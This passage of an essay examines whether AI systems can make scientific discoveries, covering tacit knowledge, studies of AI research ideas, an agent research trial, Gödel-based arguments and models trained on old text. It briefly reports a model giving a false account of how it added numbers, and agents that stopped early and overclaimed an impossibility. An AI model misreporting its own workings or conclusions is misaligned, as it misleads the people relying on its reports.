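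People who lack an experience can misunderstand others who describe it. In 1880 Francis Galton reported what happened when he asked people to picture their breakfast table. Many scientists told him that they saw nothing and had always taken talk of mental images as a figure of speech. Later researchers have doubted that scientists are unusual in this, but some people do lack mental imagery. A system that has no experiences might misunderstand descriptions of every kind of experience in the same way. But Galton discovered the misunderstanding by asking many people precise questions, and a machine could do that too.

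People don't always notice what they experience, either. In the 1660s Edme Mariotte knew from anatomy that the optic nerve enters the eye off to one side. He wondered how well people see at that spot and discovered that they don't see there at all. Everyone had always had this blind spot, but it took a theory to make someone look for it. A machine could have had the same idea, though it would have needed a sighted person to confirm it.

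Ethics may depend on experience, because much of what makes agony bad seems to be how it feels. Bourget's *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding* describes Annie, who loves animals and knows exactly how slaughterhouses work but eats meat until she visits one. A system that had never felt anything could state everything Annie knew before her visit, but it would have to take people's word that suffering matters.

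Relying on what people say about their experiences might often be enough. John Stuart Mill thought we should compare two pleasures by asking people who have had both, and a machine could do that survey better than any philosopher. The method fails when nobody has had both experiences. No one has been both a person and a hen, so people comparing their suffering have to rely on behaviour, anatomy and an analogy with their own pain. A system without experience could study the behaviour and anatomy, but it would have no pain of its own to draw the analogy from.

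## Judging which questions and ideas matter

Historians ask why Caesar crossed the Rubicon, not how many pebbles his army kicked into the river, although both questions have true answers. Telling the questions worth pursuing from the rest takes judgement of significance, which has at least four parts:

- *Choosing a problem.* Mathematicians have thousands of open questions, and nobody lives long enough to work on more than a few of them.
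- *Sensing a promising line of attack.* Jacob Tsimerman considered the idea that broke the unit-distance conjecture and found it intimidating. OpenAI's model followed it to a disproof.
- *Preferring fruitful concepts.* Mathematicians don't count 1 as a prime number. If they did, 6 would be both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, and the theorem that every number has only one factorisation into primes would need an exception. The other definition isn't false, only less useful.
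- *Deciding what a result means for people.* A trial can show that a drug adds two months of life and causes constant nausea, but not whether it is worth taking.

A system can have some of these abilities without the others. For instance, people chose the unit-distance problem, and the model found a way to approach it.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that scientists' judgement is largely *tacit knowledge*, which people use but can't put into words. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in 1966. One of his examples is cycling. A rider who starts to tip over steers into the fall, and if she leans at an angle θ while travelling at speed *v*, she has to follow a circle of radius

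$$R=\frac{v^2}{g\tan\theta}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed she needs a circle four times as wide. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it doesn't help anyone who can't ride.

Polanyi used tacit knowledge to solve a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*. The puzzle is that someone who knows what she is looking for has no need to search, while someone who doesn't know won't recognise it when she finds it. Polanyi answered that a good scientist can sense the solution before she can describe it. She uses this sense to judge whether a problem is worth working on and whether she is getting closer to solving it.

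If he was right, programmers can't write out the rules of scientific judgement. But neural networks learn from examples rather than from rules that programmers write. Some have learned to distinguish male retinas from female ones, which no ophthalmologist could have explained how to do. So tacit knowledge may be no harder for a network to learn than any other kind, as long as there are enough examples.

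The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a chair stands out to us as something to sit on because our legs get tired, our knees bend, and we grew up among people who sit on chairs. He thought that a network without our bodies, needs and social life would generalise from its examples in ways that people find pointless, which is roughly what happens in shortcut learning. He and his brother Stuart also argued that beginners follow rules while experts see immediately what matters, and that learners become experts only if they are emotionally involved enough to feel bad about their mistakes.

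Chess was one of the Dreyfus brothers' main examples of expertise, but it now counts against this argument. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which has no body and presumably no feelings, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. It learned from a numerical reward, which served the purpose the brothers had assigned to feelings. But a chess player finds out who won at the end of every game, while scientists may wait decades to find out whether they chose a good problem.

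### Significance and human interests

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Philip Kitcher argues that the significance of a scientific question depends on human interests. He compares scientific theories to maps. A walker's map shows footpaths and hills, while a map of the London Underground leaves these out and distorts the distances between stations. Both can be accurate, but neither is better for every purpose. Similarly, scientists have to select from infinitely many truths about the world. Some questions matter because people want to cure diseases or predict storms, and others because people are curious. A question about one gene in a fruit fly can get its significance from the broader question of how embryos develop.

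The number of consequences a truth has can't be what makes it important, because even 17 + 18 = 35 has infinitely many. We would have to count only the consequences worth having, and which ones those are depends on human interests. So although Newton's law of gravity would cover comets, moons and tides even if nobody cared, that range alone doesn't make it important regardless of who is asking.

Buccella (2026), in *Should We Expect AI to 'Do' Science?*, goes further, arguing that science has authority only because of shared human goals and experiences, and that fully automating it would produce a caricature of science. Kitcher's view doesn't imply these conclusions. If human interests determine what is significant, a machine might only need to know what those interests are. Similarly, a travel agent who hates beaches can still plan a good beach holiday, because the holiday has to suit the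 customer.

### Predicting values and having them

Being good at predicting what experts will value is different from caring about those things. A literary agent who is sick of crime novels, for example, may still know which ones will sell. Researchers can test this predictive skill by checking predictions against what the experts later say or do. Caring shows in what someone pursues without being asked and what they give up for it, and on some views it also requires conscious feeling.

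Judging which ideas matter can't consist only of predicting what other scientists will value. John Maynard Keynes described a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the winner is whoever comes closest to the average choice. A clever reader ignores her own taste and guesses what the others will pick, and the others do the same. If every scientist did this, there would be no independent judgments to predict, so somebody has to care about a question or idea for its own sake.

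An AI system can make a discovery without needing to care which questions matter. José Penadés and his team wanted to know how DNA spreads between bacteria, and Google's co-scientist proposed an answer.

Judging which ideas matter is harder when someone cares about a subject before anyone else does. In the 1870s and 1880s Georg Cantor developed a theory of infinite sets against the opposition of Leopold Kronecker, one of the most influential mathematicians in Germany. A system that correctly predicted Kronecker's verdict would have recommended that Cantor stop. It would have recommended continuing if it had predicted the verdict of mathematicians in the 1920s, but they came to value infinite sets partly because Cantor had persisted.

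Developers can build something like a stance into a program. Krenn and Champion describe programs that receive a reward for taking actions whose results they can't yet predict. These programs learn to play many video games without using the score. But in 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let one such program change the channel. The program couldn't predict the next picture, so the television distracted it from exploring the maze. The reward gave the program a kind of curiosity but no way to judge which surprises mattered.

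People can't fully explain what interests them either. In Krenn's project, more than a hundred research group leaders helped rate over 4,000 AI-generated ideas, and he and Champion say they still can't explain what makes an idea interesting.

### Research ideas before and after testing

The best controlled comparison of human and AI research ideas had two stages. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers each wrote one idea about *prompting* (improving a language model's answers by changing its instructions) on one of seven topics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each topic and ranked them. Then 79 researchers, including some who had written ideas, reviewed the proposals without knowing which were human. They rated the AI's top ideas as more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The overall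 scores were close, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones.

Only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the AI generated were distinct. Most of the researchers came up with their ideas on the spot rather than submitting their best, and on average they ranked them around the top 43% of their past ideas.

The reviewers also hardly agreed with one another. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and checked whether both ranked the same ideas near the top or the bottom. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The best AI judge agreed with the human reviewers 53.3% of the time.

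A good idea also has to work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI's. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers scored without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
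|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Some AI ideas had looked exciting because they included large studies with native speakers or other experts, which were too expensive to run. Leaving those ideas out didn't change the result. The experiment doesn't show that the AI ideas ended up worse than the human ones, because the remaining difference could be due to chance when each idea is treated as one data point.

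The study does show that reviewers overrated the AI's ideas at first, which reflects badly on their judgement as well as the model's. An idea's score before the project was carried out was mostly a poor predictor of its score afterwards. For the AI ideas, the more exciting a proposal had seemed, the less exciting the finished project tended to be. People may be worse at judging research ideas than is commonly thought, at least when they have only a proposal to go on. The AI ideas also came from a 2024 model and from one narrow field.

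### Six days with an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents' judgement over a whole research project. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results on the conference's six-point scale.

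The agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors gave the two papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents did poorly when those hypotheses ran into problems. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other had to design a detector for data that differ from what a model was trained on. It gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

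The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. These reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but mixed fatal flaws with minor ones. The agents treated both as about equally important, and added caveats when they needed to run a new experiment. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers focus on technical validity and pay too little attention to novelty.

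The agents seem to have lacked skill more than persistence, though the evidence is only one run. Both appeared not to care, since they left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they added a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. That agent spent the whole budget in just over two days and still made no novel contribution.

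Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. The researchers acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They disagree about whether the failures show poor judgement, a lack of creativity or a tendency to get stuck on an early conclusion. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in this kind of research.

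### Learning taste from citations

Defenders of AI can reply that a model could learn scientific taste, like any other skill, from enough data and a suitable reward. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had far more citations than the other. They then trained a language model to reason about the titles and abstracts and predict which paper had more citations, rewarding correct predictions.

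In the test, the model saw each pair of papers twice, in both orders, and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised its score from 69.7% to 82.7%. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were newer than any in its training data. Training also helped on pairs by the same researcher, so the model hadn't just learned to recognise famous names.

This is good evidence that the trained model can predict what scientists will cite. But citations are an imperfect measure of significance, and it is easier to tell a successful paper from an unsuccessful one than to choose between two promising ideas. The model also predicted which of two papers got more attention online with 86.3% accuracy, so it may have learned what is popular as much as what is important.

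Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this judge to train a model to propose ideas. The model wrote a group of *G* ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea earned the reward

$$r=\frac{\text{number of comparisons won}}{G-1}.$$

An idea that beats five of the seven others in its group scores 5/7. After training, the larger of two models beat its earlier version in 81.5% of comparisons. But other language models judged those comparisons, and nobody carried out the ideas. The experiments on prompting showed how much an AI idea's score can fall once somebody tries the idea.

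A model that learns the average taste of a field might also overlook the next Cantor. Two later projects, *TIGER* (2026) and *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026), aim to learn the taste of individual researchers instead.

The deeper difficulty is that a conceptual breakthrough can take a century to test, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Grant Sanderson*. In his interview *Terence Tao* (2026), Patel points out that Copernicus's theory at first made worse predictions than Ptolemy's. He thinks it survived because of judgement that nobody can yet articulate, let alone turn into a reward. Networks may still be able to learn this judgement, since they can learn tacit knowledge from examples. But there are perhaps a few dozen such examples in history, compared with hundreds of thousands of pairs of papers.

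Human taste can't identify which ideas matter any sooner, and it is often wrong. Tao recounts in the same interview that Kepler believed the five regular solids, such as the cube, fitted between the spheres of the six known planets. The theory was false, but Kepler found it beautiful, and his attachment to it led him to seek better observations, which he used to work out the true shape of the orbits. A judge that correctly rejected the theory might have prevented that discovery.

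### What solving problems is for

In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026, Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to the wider ends of mathematics. The Indian Express reports that he called further blind optimisation of problem-solving "actively harmful" to the field's long-term health. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape but aren't the destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach mathematicians more than the final solution. If a machine reaches the solution too quickly, mathematicians may never explore the other routes.

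The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports a related argument from March. People who prove a theorem slowly also develop expertise and find new research directions, and Tao thinks people can lose these benefits when they use AI to help with proofs.

Tao's argument shows that a count of solved problems is the wrong measure of machines' taste, not that machines lack taste. No single measure is an obvious replacement. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for ‘Good’ Mathematics?*, when Tao asked in 2007 what makes mathematics good, the candidates included rigour, elegance and real-world usefulness. These can conflict, so a developer who wanted to reward good mathematics would have to decide how much each one counts.

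The argument also applies less well outside pure mathematics. Someone who is going blind wants a treatment that works, regardless of how much scientists learned while looking for it.

Tao is also concerned about who chooses the problems. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Tao fears AI is being used on mathematics mainly to test models, not to help science. A famous conjecture makes a good test whether or not its solution leads to further mathematics. At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao urged his colleagues to decide for themselves where to use AI, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). A company could train a model to predict which open problems would teach mathematicians the most, but it would first have to value that more than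 publicity.

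## Whether missing understanding limits discovery

Suppose AI systems lack some kind of understanding that people have. If the lack affects what they can discover, there should be some results that people can reach and the systems can't, and anyone who argues that missing understanding holds AI back has to say what those results are. Otherwise, the lack doesn't matter for discovery, though it could matter for other reasons, such as whether the systems deserve moral concern.

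This dilemma is too simple, because a system that lacks some human understanding may be able to make up for it by other means, though more slowly. Knut Nordby couldn't see colours, but he realised he could identify them with a few filters. This would have taken him longer than seeing them, but he could still have identified any colour.

How much the extra cost matters depends on how fast it grows. On Timothy Gowers's measure of a proof's difficulty, someone who lacks a hint of *k* bits may have to try 2<sup>*k*</sup> possibilities. If each attempt costs a machine a thousandth of what it costs a person, the machine can make up for about

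$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10\ \text{bits}$$

of missing insight at the price of a single human attempt. A machine that lacks 40 bits needs about a trillion attempts, which would cost as much as a billion human ones. Halving the price of computing buys only one more bit. So a lack can work like a ceiling in practice even when nothing is impossible in principle.

This makes failures hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many of Epoch AI's open conjectures once it had larger budgets and repeated attempts. Its results on the smaller budget therefore understated what it could solve, and nobody knows how many of the remaining conjectures it would solve with more money. Still, several philosophers and scientists think they can show that machines, or at least machines of the present kind, have a limit that more computing won't remove.

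### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of mathematical logic proves that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994.

The theorem concerns *formal systems*, which have fixed axioms and rules, so that a program can check any proof. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system includes basic arithmetic and never contradicts itself, there are true statements about whole numbers that it can't prove. In outline, he did it like this:

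1. He gave every symbol a number, which turns every formula into a number too. If "0" is symbol 1 and "=" is symbol 2, the formula "0 = 0" becomes 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> × 5<sup>1</sup> = 90. Anyone can recover the formula by factorising 90.
2. Claims about proofs then become claims about numbers, so the system can express them.
3. He constructed a formula G that amounts to "this system has no proof of G".
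4. If the system had a proof of G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G. So a consistent system has no proof of G. That is exactly what G claims, so G is true.

Lucas reasoned from this as follows:

1. A machine that proves theorems follows fixed rules, so its theorems are those of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a formula G that it can't prove.
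3. A mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So no machine can do everything that a mathematician can.

The weak point is the third premise. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent. The machine can prove this too, but it can't prove that the system is consistent. As Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960, the mathematician has an advantage only if she can tell that it is. She may be able to tell this for a short list of axioms, but hardly for a program complicated enough to match everything she can do.

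Experts have misjudged even short lists of axioms. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on a handful of them, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out that they led to a contradiction, while the second volume of Frege's work was being printed.

Lucas replied that people correct their contradictions when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove any statement. But correcting some contradictions doesn't show that none are left, and a machine can correct mistakes too. Alan Turing had already observed in 1947 that theorems like Gödel's apply to machines that never make mistakes, and don't rule out intelligence in machines that sometimes make them, as language models do.

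People also have blind spots like the machine's. C. H. Whiteley suggested the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. This blind spot doesn't make him a worse philosopher than everyone else.

Penrose's later version concerns the mathematical community's most secure beliefs rather than one person's. He argued that if mathematicians knew which formal system captured their own reasoning, and trusted it, they would also know that the system's Gödel sentence, G, is true, which the system can't prove. His critics accept something like this but conclude only that mathematicians could still be machines whose rules they can't know. Penrose found that implausible, but it seems less strange now that engineers build networks that do mathematics by rules nobody can write down in a usable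 form. Gödel himself concluded in 1951 only that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are problems in arithmetic that no human mind can ever solve.

Even if Lucas were right, a program that tries every possible text in order of length would eventually find a proof of any theorem that has a proof Lean accepts. The only limit is the amount of computation required, which can be enormous. With 100 symbols to choose from, there are 10<sup>2000</sup> texts of 1,000 characters. Understanding lets a mathematician avoid almost all of that search.

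### Guessing explanations

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford and one of the founders of quantum computing, does not think that machines have a ceiling in principle. Brains obey the laws of physics, he argues, and a computer can simulate any physical process. His doubts are about machines that learn from data. They come from Karl Popper's philosophy of science, and we can set them out in four steps:

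1. Infinitely many theories fit any set of data.
2. So nobody can derive an explanation from data. Scientists have to guess one and then criticise it.
3. Systems that learn from data extract patterns and don't guess explanations.
4. So these systems can't produce explanatory theories.

The first step is correct. Kepler's rule gives a planet's period as *r*<sup>1.5</sup>, where *r* is its distance from the Sun. If the known planets are at distances *r*₁ to *r<sub>n</sub>*, then

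$$T = r^{1.5} + c\,(r-r_1)(r-r_2)\cdots(r-r_n)$$

fits them exactly as well for any number *c*, because the extra term is zero at each of them. The formulas disagree only about planets that nobody has seen. Something other than the data has to favour the first one.

Popper mocked the *bucket theory* of the mind, the idea that knowledge flows in through the senses like water into a bucket. Deutsch uses the phrase in an interview, Sana Labs' *David Deutsch*, where he also agrees that creativity evolved because people who understood the explanation of a behaviour could learn it from a few examples instead of many. The amount of language children need fits this idea. By one estimate, a five-year-old has heard about 36.5 million words, while the largest language models of early 2024 learned from about 13 trillion, or 356,000 times as many. But the child has also seen and touched things for five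 years, and evolution had shaped her brain before she heard anything.

The third step is the doubtful one. A network gets its adjustable numbers by learning from data, but that doesn't explain what it can do with them afterwards. FunSearch proposed new programs, tested them and kept the best, which is a simple form of guessing and criticism. Deutsch could answer that people gave FunSearch its problem and its standard of criticism. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", and that we recognise people as intelligent by telling their story.

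On 24 September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked Deutsch what would change his mind. Altman imagined a future GPT-8 that had worked out *quantum gravity*, a theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. GPT-8 could also explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing.

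His agreement makes his view testable, but the test has two problems. First, a model's story about itself may be false, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added numbers was. Second, physicists might be unable to tell whether GPT-8's theory was true. They expect the effects of quantum gravity to become strong at about 10<sup>−35</sup> metres, but the largest particle accelerator can probe distances only down to about 10<sup>−19</sup> metres. Until someone finds an indirect test, they would have to judge the theory by its consistency and by how well it explains what they already know.

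### Believing against the evidence

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that new knowledge often begins with a belief that goes beyond the available data or even contradicts it. Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the geologist Joseph LeConte argued that people would never build a flying machine, because no bird over 50 pounds can fly. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, said he had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in the idea. In 1903 the *New York Times* estimated that building a flying machine would take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew that December. Wilbur had described himself in a letter as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

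Felin and Holweg argue that a language model can't have a belief like Wright's, because its output depends on what its training text claims most often. In their example, a model trained in 1633 on everything published by then would describe Galileo's claim that the Earth moves round the Sun as delusional, because far more texts put the Earth at the centre.

Felin and Holweg admit that they picked the case of flight because the belief turned out to be true. People also held on to astrology and perpetual motion despite the evidence. We would need to know how often such beliefs turn out to be true. If one in a thousand does, a machine that could easily test a thousand of them might do better than a person committed to one.

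LeConte's evidence was also weaker than it looked. If one bird has the same shape as another but is twice as long, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square inch of wing has to support twice the weight. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the larger bird must fly about 41% faster to stay up. The power needed per pound is proportional to speed, so it also rises by about 41%, and the bird's muscles don't provide that. LeConte's birds therefore fit both the theory that heavy things can't fly and the theory that heavy things can't fly on muscle power. The Wrights' aircraft flew with a petrol engine and weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot, fifteen times LeConte's limit.

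So the Wrights' belief went against expert opinion more than against the evidence. This supports Felin and Holweg's view that a theory is worth more than a correlation. But it also suggests that good reasoning about birds and engines could have led to the same belief, with no need for faith.

Their claim that a language model "is not able to generate new knowledge or solve new problems" now looks wrong. The final version of their paper came out in December 2024, and 17 months later OpenAI's model disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which most mathematicians believed. A system that only repeated the majority view would have tried to prove the conjecture. One reason for the difference may be that developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers, however unpopular those answers are.

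A defender of Felin and Holweg could fairly say that mathematics is a special case, because a model can check a proof without leaving the computer, while Galileo's claim was about the world. But people could not settle that claim in 1633 either. Galileo's telescope had refuted Ptolemy by showing that Venus goes round the Sun, but it had not refuted Tycho Brahe, who thought that the Sun circled a motionless Earth and carried the other planets with it. If Brahe was wrong, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly over the year as the Earth moves. Friedrich Bessel first measured such a shift in 1838. It was about a third of a second of arc, some 200 times too small for the naked eye to see.

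### Waiting for instruments

Some limits on discovery don't depend on how well anyone understands the subject. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) presents what it calls a formal bound, under which a language model's knowledge is "strictly confined" to a region defined by its training data. If this means that a trained network can't be right about cases missing from its data, it is false, because the network that Freeborn trained on 60% of the possible sums in modular addition eventually got nearly all the others right. A critic could reply that those other sums follow the same rule as the training sums, while new physics may not follow the rules behind a model's training data. If the claim is instead that a model can't work out by reasoning alone what a new instrument will record, it is often true, but it is equally true of people.

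Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) argue in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* that observation is the main limit on modern astronomy. Breakthroughs come when a new instrument, such as the James Webb Space Telescope or the gravitational wave detector LIGO, collects data that doesn't fit existing theory. They think this is why papers in which an AI rediscovers Newton's laws have had little influence on astronomers, who spend little time deriving equations.

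Even Kepler's work depended on better measurements. His circular orbit for Mars disagreed with Brahe's observations by up to eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. Earlier astronomers' measurements were often off by more than that, so with their data he would have had no reason to give up the circle.

Good reasoning can reduce the number of observations that science needs, but only so far. Suppose that 1,000 theories fit everything known today, and that any experiment has two possible outcomes. The best experiment eliminates half of the theories, whichever way it comes out, so a perfect reasoner needs about ten experiments to find the true one, because

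$$2^{10} = 1{,}024.$$

A poor reasoner who tests one theory at a time might need 999 experiments. Better reasoning could avoid 989 of them, but the other ten would still be necessary, and they will take decades if each one needs a new telescope.

AI can also help with observation. Krenn's algorithms designed detectors, and Ting and colleagues note that machine learning is very good at finding patterns that astronomers missed in old data. But they worry that astronomers who hand over too much of their work to AI will get worse at inventing new ways to observe.

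Slow progress in a field is poor evidence that the AI systems used in it lack understanding. To show that they lack it, someone would have to compare them with people who have the same data and instruments.

### Limits that people predicted

Ting and colleagues think that AI does much better at *well-structured* problems, which have clear goals and methods, than at *ill-structured* ones, which someone has to formulate first. The terms come from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, poses this difficulty on a small scale. Its simple games, all of which people can solve, come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things.

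When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. These gains suggest that the low score in March was not good evidence that AI systems lack something basic that every human player has.

Astra's score depends on its *harness*, the software that describes the game to the model and carries out its moves. The 62.7% figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, which allows a fair comparison between models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it plays. The model was the same both times, so the extra 37 points came from the change of harness, which made up for most of whatever Astra lacked.

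Astra may have closed the gap without coming to understand games as people do. Developers had known about this kind of game for months and could train on similar ones, and a fractured understanding, made up of many local rules, might be enough for a high score. The result also doesn't show that Astra can find problems in science. The designers gave each game a goal that a person could discover, whereas a scientist's puzzling measurement may come from an unknown law or from a fault such as a loose cable. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

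Some predicted limits do hold. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, and nobody has ever built one. Physicists later explained why when they established that energy is conserved. LeConte had only a correlation between weight and flightlessness. Most predictions about what AI will never do have been more like LeConte's, because they start from what systems haven't done yet and don't identify a mechanism that would stop them. Gödel's theorem does state an impossibility, but most scientists will never run into it.

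### Models that have read only old text

AI's best results so far answer questions within theories people already had, so they are weak evidence about whether AI could invent the concepts for a new theory. In early 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested testing this more directly by giving a system all the knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it produces general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

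Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, had already worked out how such a test might run:

1. The developers settle how they will train their system before they know which discovery the judges will choose.
2. The judges collect all the data from before the discovery and remove anything later.
3. The system trains on this and then receives the questions that puzzled the discoverers, without any hint that an answer exists.
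4. It may request experiments. The judges supply the results if people at the time could have done the experiment at a reasonable cost.
5. It stops when it has an answer or decides that it can't find one.

Keeping out later knowledge matters because a modern model that "discovers" relativity may only be remembering it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) asked a language model to pick which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation, for instance Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's theory of the aether. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names but only 48% with the names replaced, when guessing would give 50%. Even with the names replaced, it always got relativity right, because it could recognise the formula (1 − *v*²)<sup>−1/2</sup> whatever letters were used.

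The choice of date matters too. By 1911 Einstein had already argued that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and had predicted that the Sun bends starlight, though by only half the true amount. He didn't yet have the idea of curved spacetime. In 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann published a first theory that used it, but its equations were wrong. A system given their paper would have much less left to discover.

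Researchers have begun to build suitable models. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text published before 1931. This cutoff is too late for Hassabis's test, but researchers could test whether the model can discover Gödel's theorem or nuclear fission instead. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with an earlier cutoff and a way to check that cutoff using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If the model can recall events from after 1913, later text has leaked into its training data. Neither project has reported that its model rediscovered a major theory.

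*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026) comes closest to testing Felin and Holweg's imaginary model. De Bernardis trained a small model on old books with astronomy filtered out, then on astronomical works from before Copernicus with any mention of a Sun-centred system removed. The model then completed sentences, such as one about why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. About 6% of its completions mentioned that the Earth moves, but they were mostly incoherent.

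De Bernardis suggests that the model recombined patterns from other material. But its completions mentioned a moving Earth slightly more often before it was trained on any of the astronomy, at about 8%, than afterward. The idea could have come from modern books that the filter missed, or from Aristotle and Ptolemy, who discuss a moving Earth in order to reject it and whose works were in the training text. With 110 million adjustable numbers, the model was far too small to reason about planets, so the experiment doesn't show how a capable model would have interpreted Galileo.

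Benrimoh and colleagues don't treat it as decisive if a model trained only on text available in 1911 fails to arrive at general relativity, because much less old text survives and training a capable model on it is difficult. Such a system might still make an equally great discovery from everything written since.

Inventing the physics is another way to keep a model from remembering the answer. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three worlds described in everyday language. In the first, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration, so a cart stops as soon as nobody pushes it. The second follows Aristotle's physics, and the third, Decay World, has new laws in four areas. The models had to infer the laws from 10 to 12 observations, state them precisely and predict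 new cases. They passed 6 of 15 runs in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in Decay World.

In Decay World, the models nearly always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often got the amount wrong because they reverted to the formulas of real physics. The same mistake is easy to make in the world where force is proportional to speed. If someone pushes a cart from rest with a constant force for twice as long, it goes twice as far in that world, but four times as far in the real world if there is no friction. When a run contained a mistake, the models' own reviews missed it at least two-thirds of the time.

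These results suggest that the models could find the rough form of an unfamiliar theory but had trouble keeping familiar physics out of it. The sample is small, though, language models did much of the marking, and stronger models have appeared since. Physicists trained on Newton's laws might make the same mistakes, and testing them on the same three worlds would show how often.

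## Results that people can check but do not yet understand

AI systems can also produce results that the people who use them can check but do not yet understand. Since November 2026 mathematicians have known that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but hardly any of them can explain why. For most of history, knowing that a theorem was true and understanding why went together, because the only way to check a proof was to follow it.

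### What the hypothesis claims

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide evenly. They become rarer further along the number line. There are 25 of them up to 100, or 25%, but 78,498 up to a million, or 7.8%. As a teenager Carl Friedrich Gauss guessed that near a large number *t*, about one number in every ln *t* is prime. Adding this up as far as *x* gives an estimate of how many primes there are:

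$$\int_2^x \frac{dt}{\ln t}$$

For a million, the estimate is about 130 too high. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error is always below √*x* ln *x* / (8π) once *x* is above 2,657. At a million, that limit is about 550.

Bernhard Riemann approached the primes through the *zeta function*:

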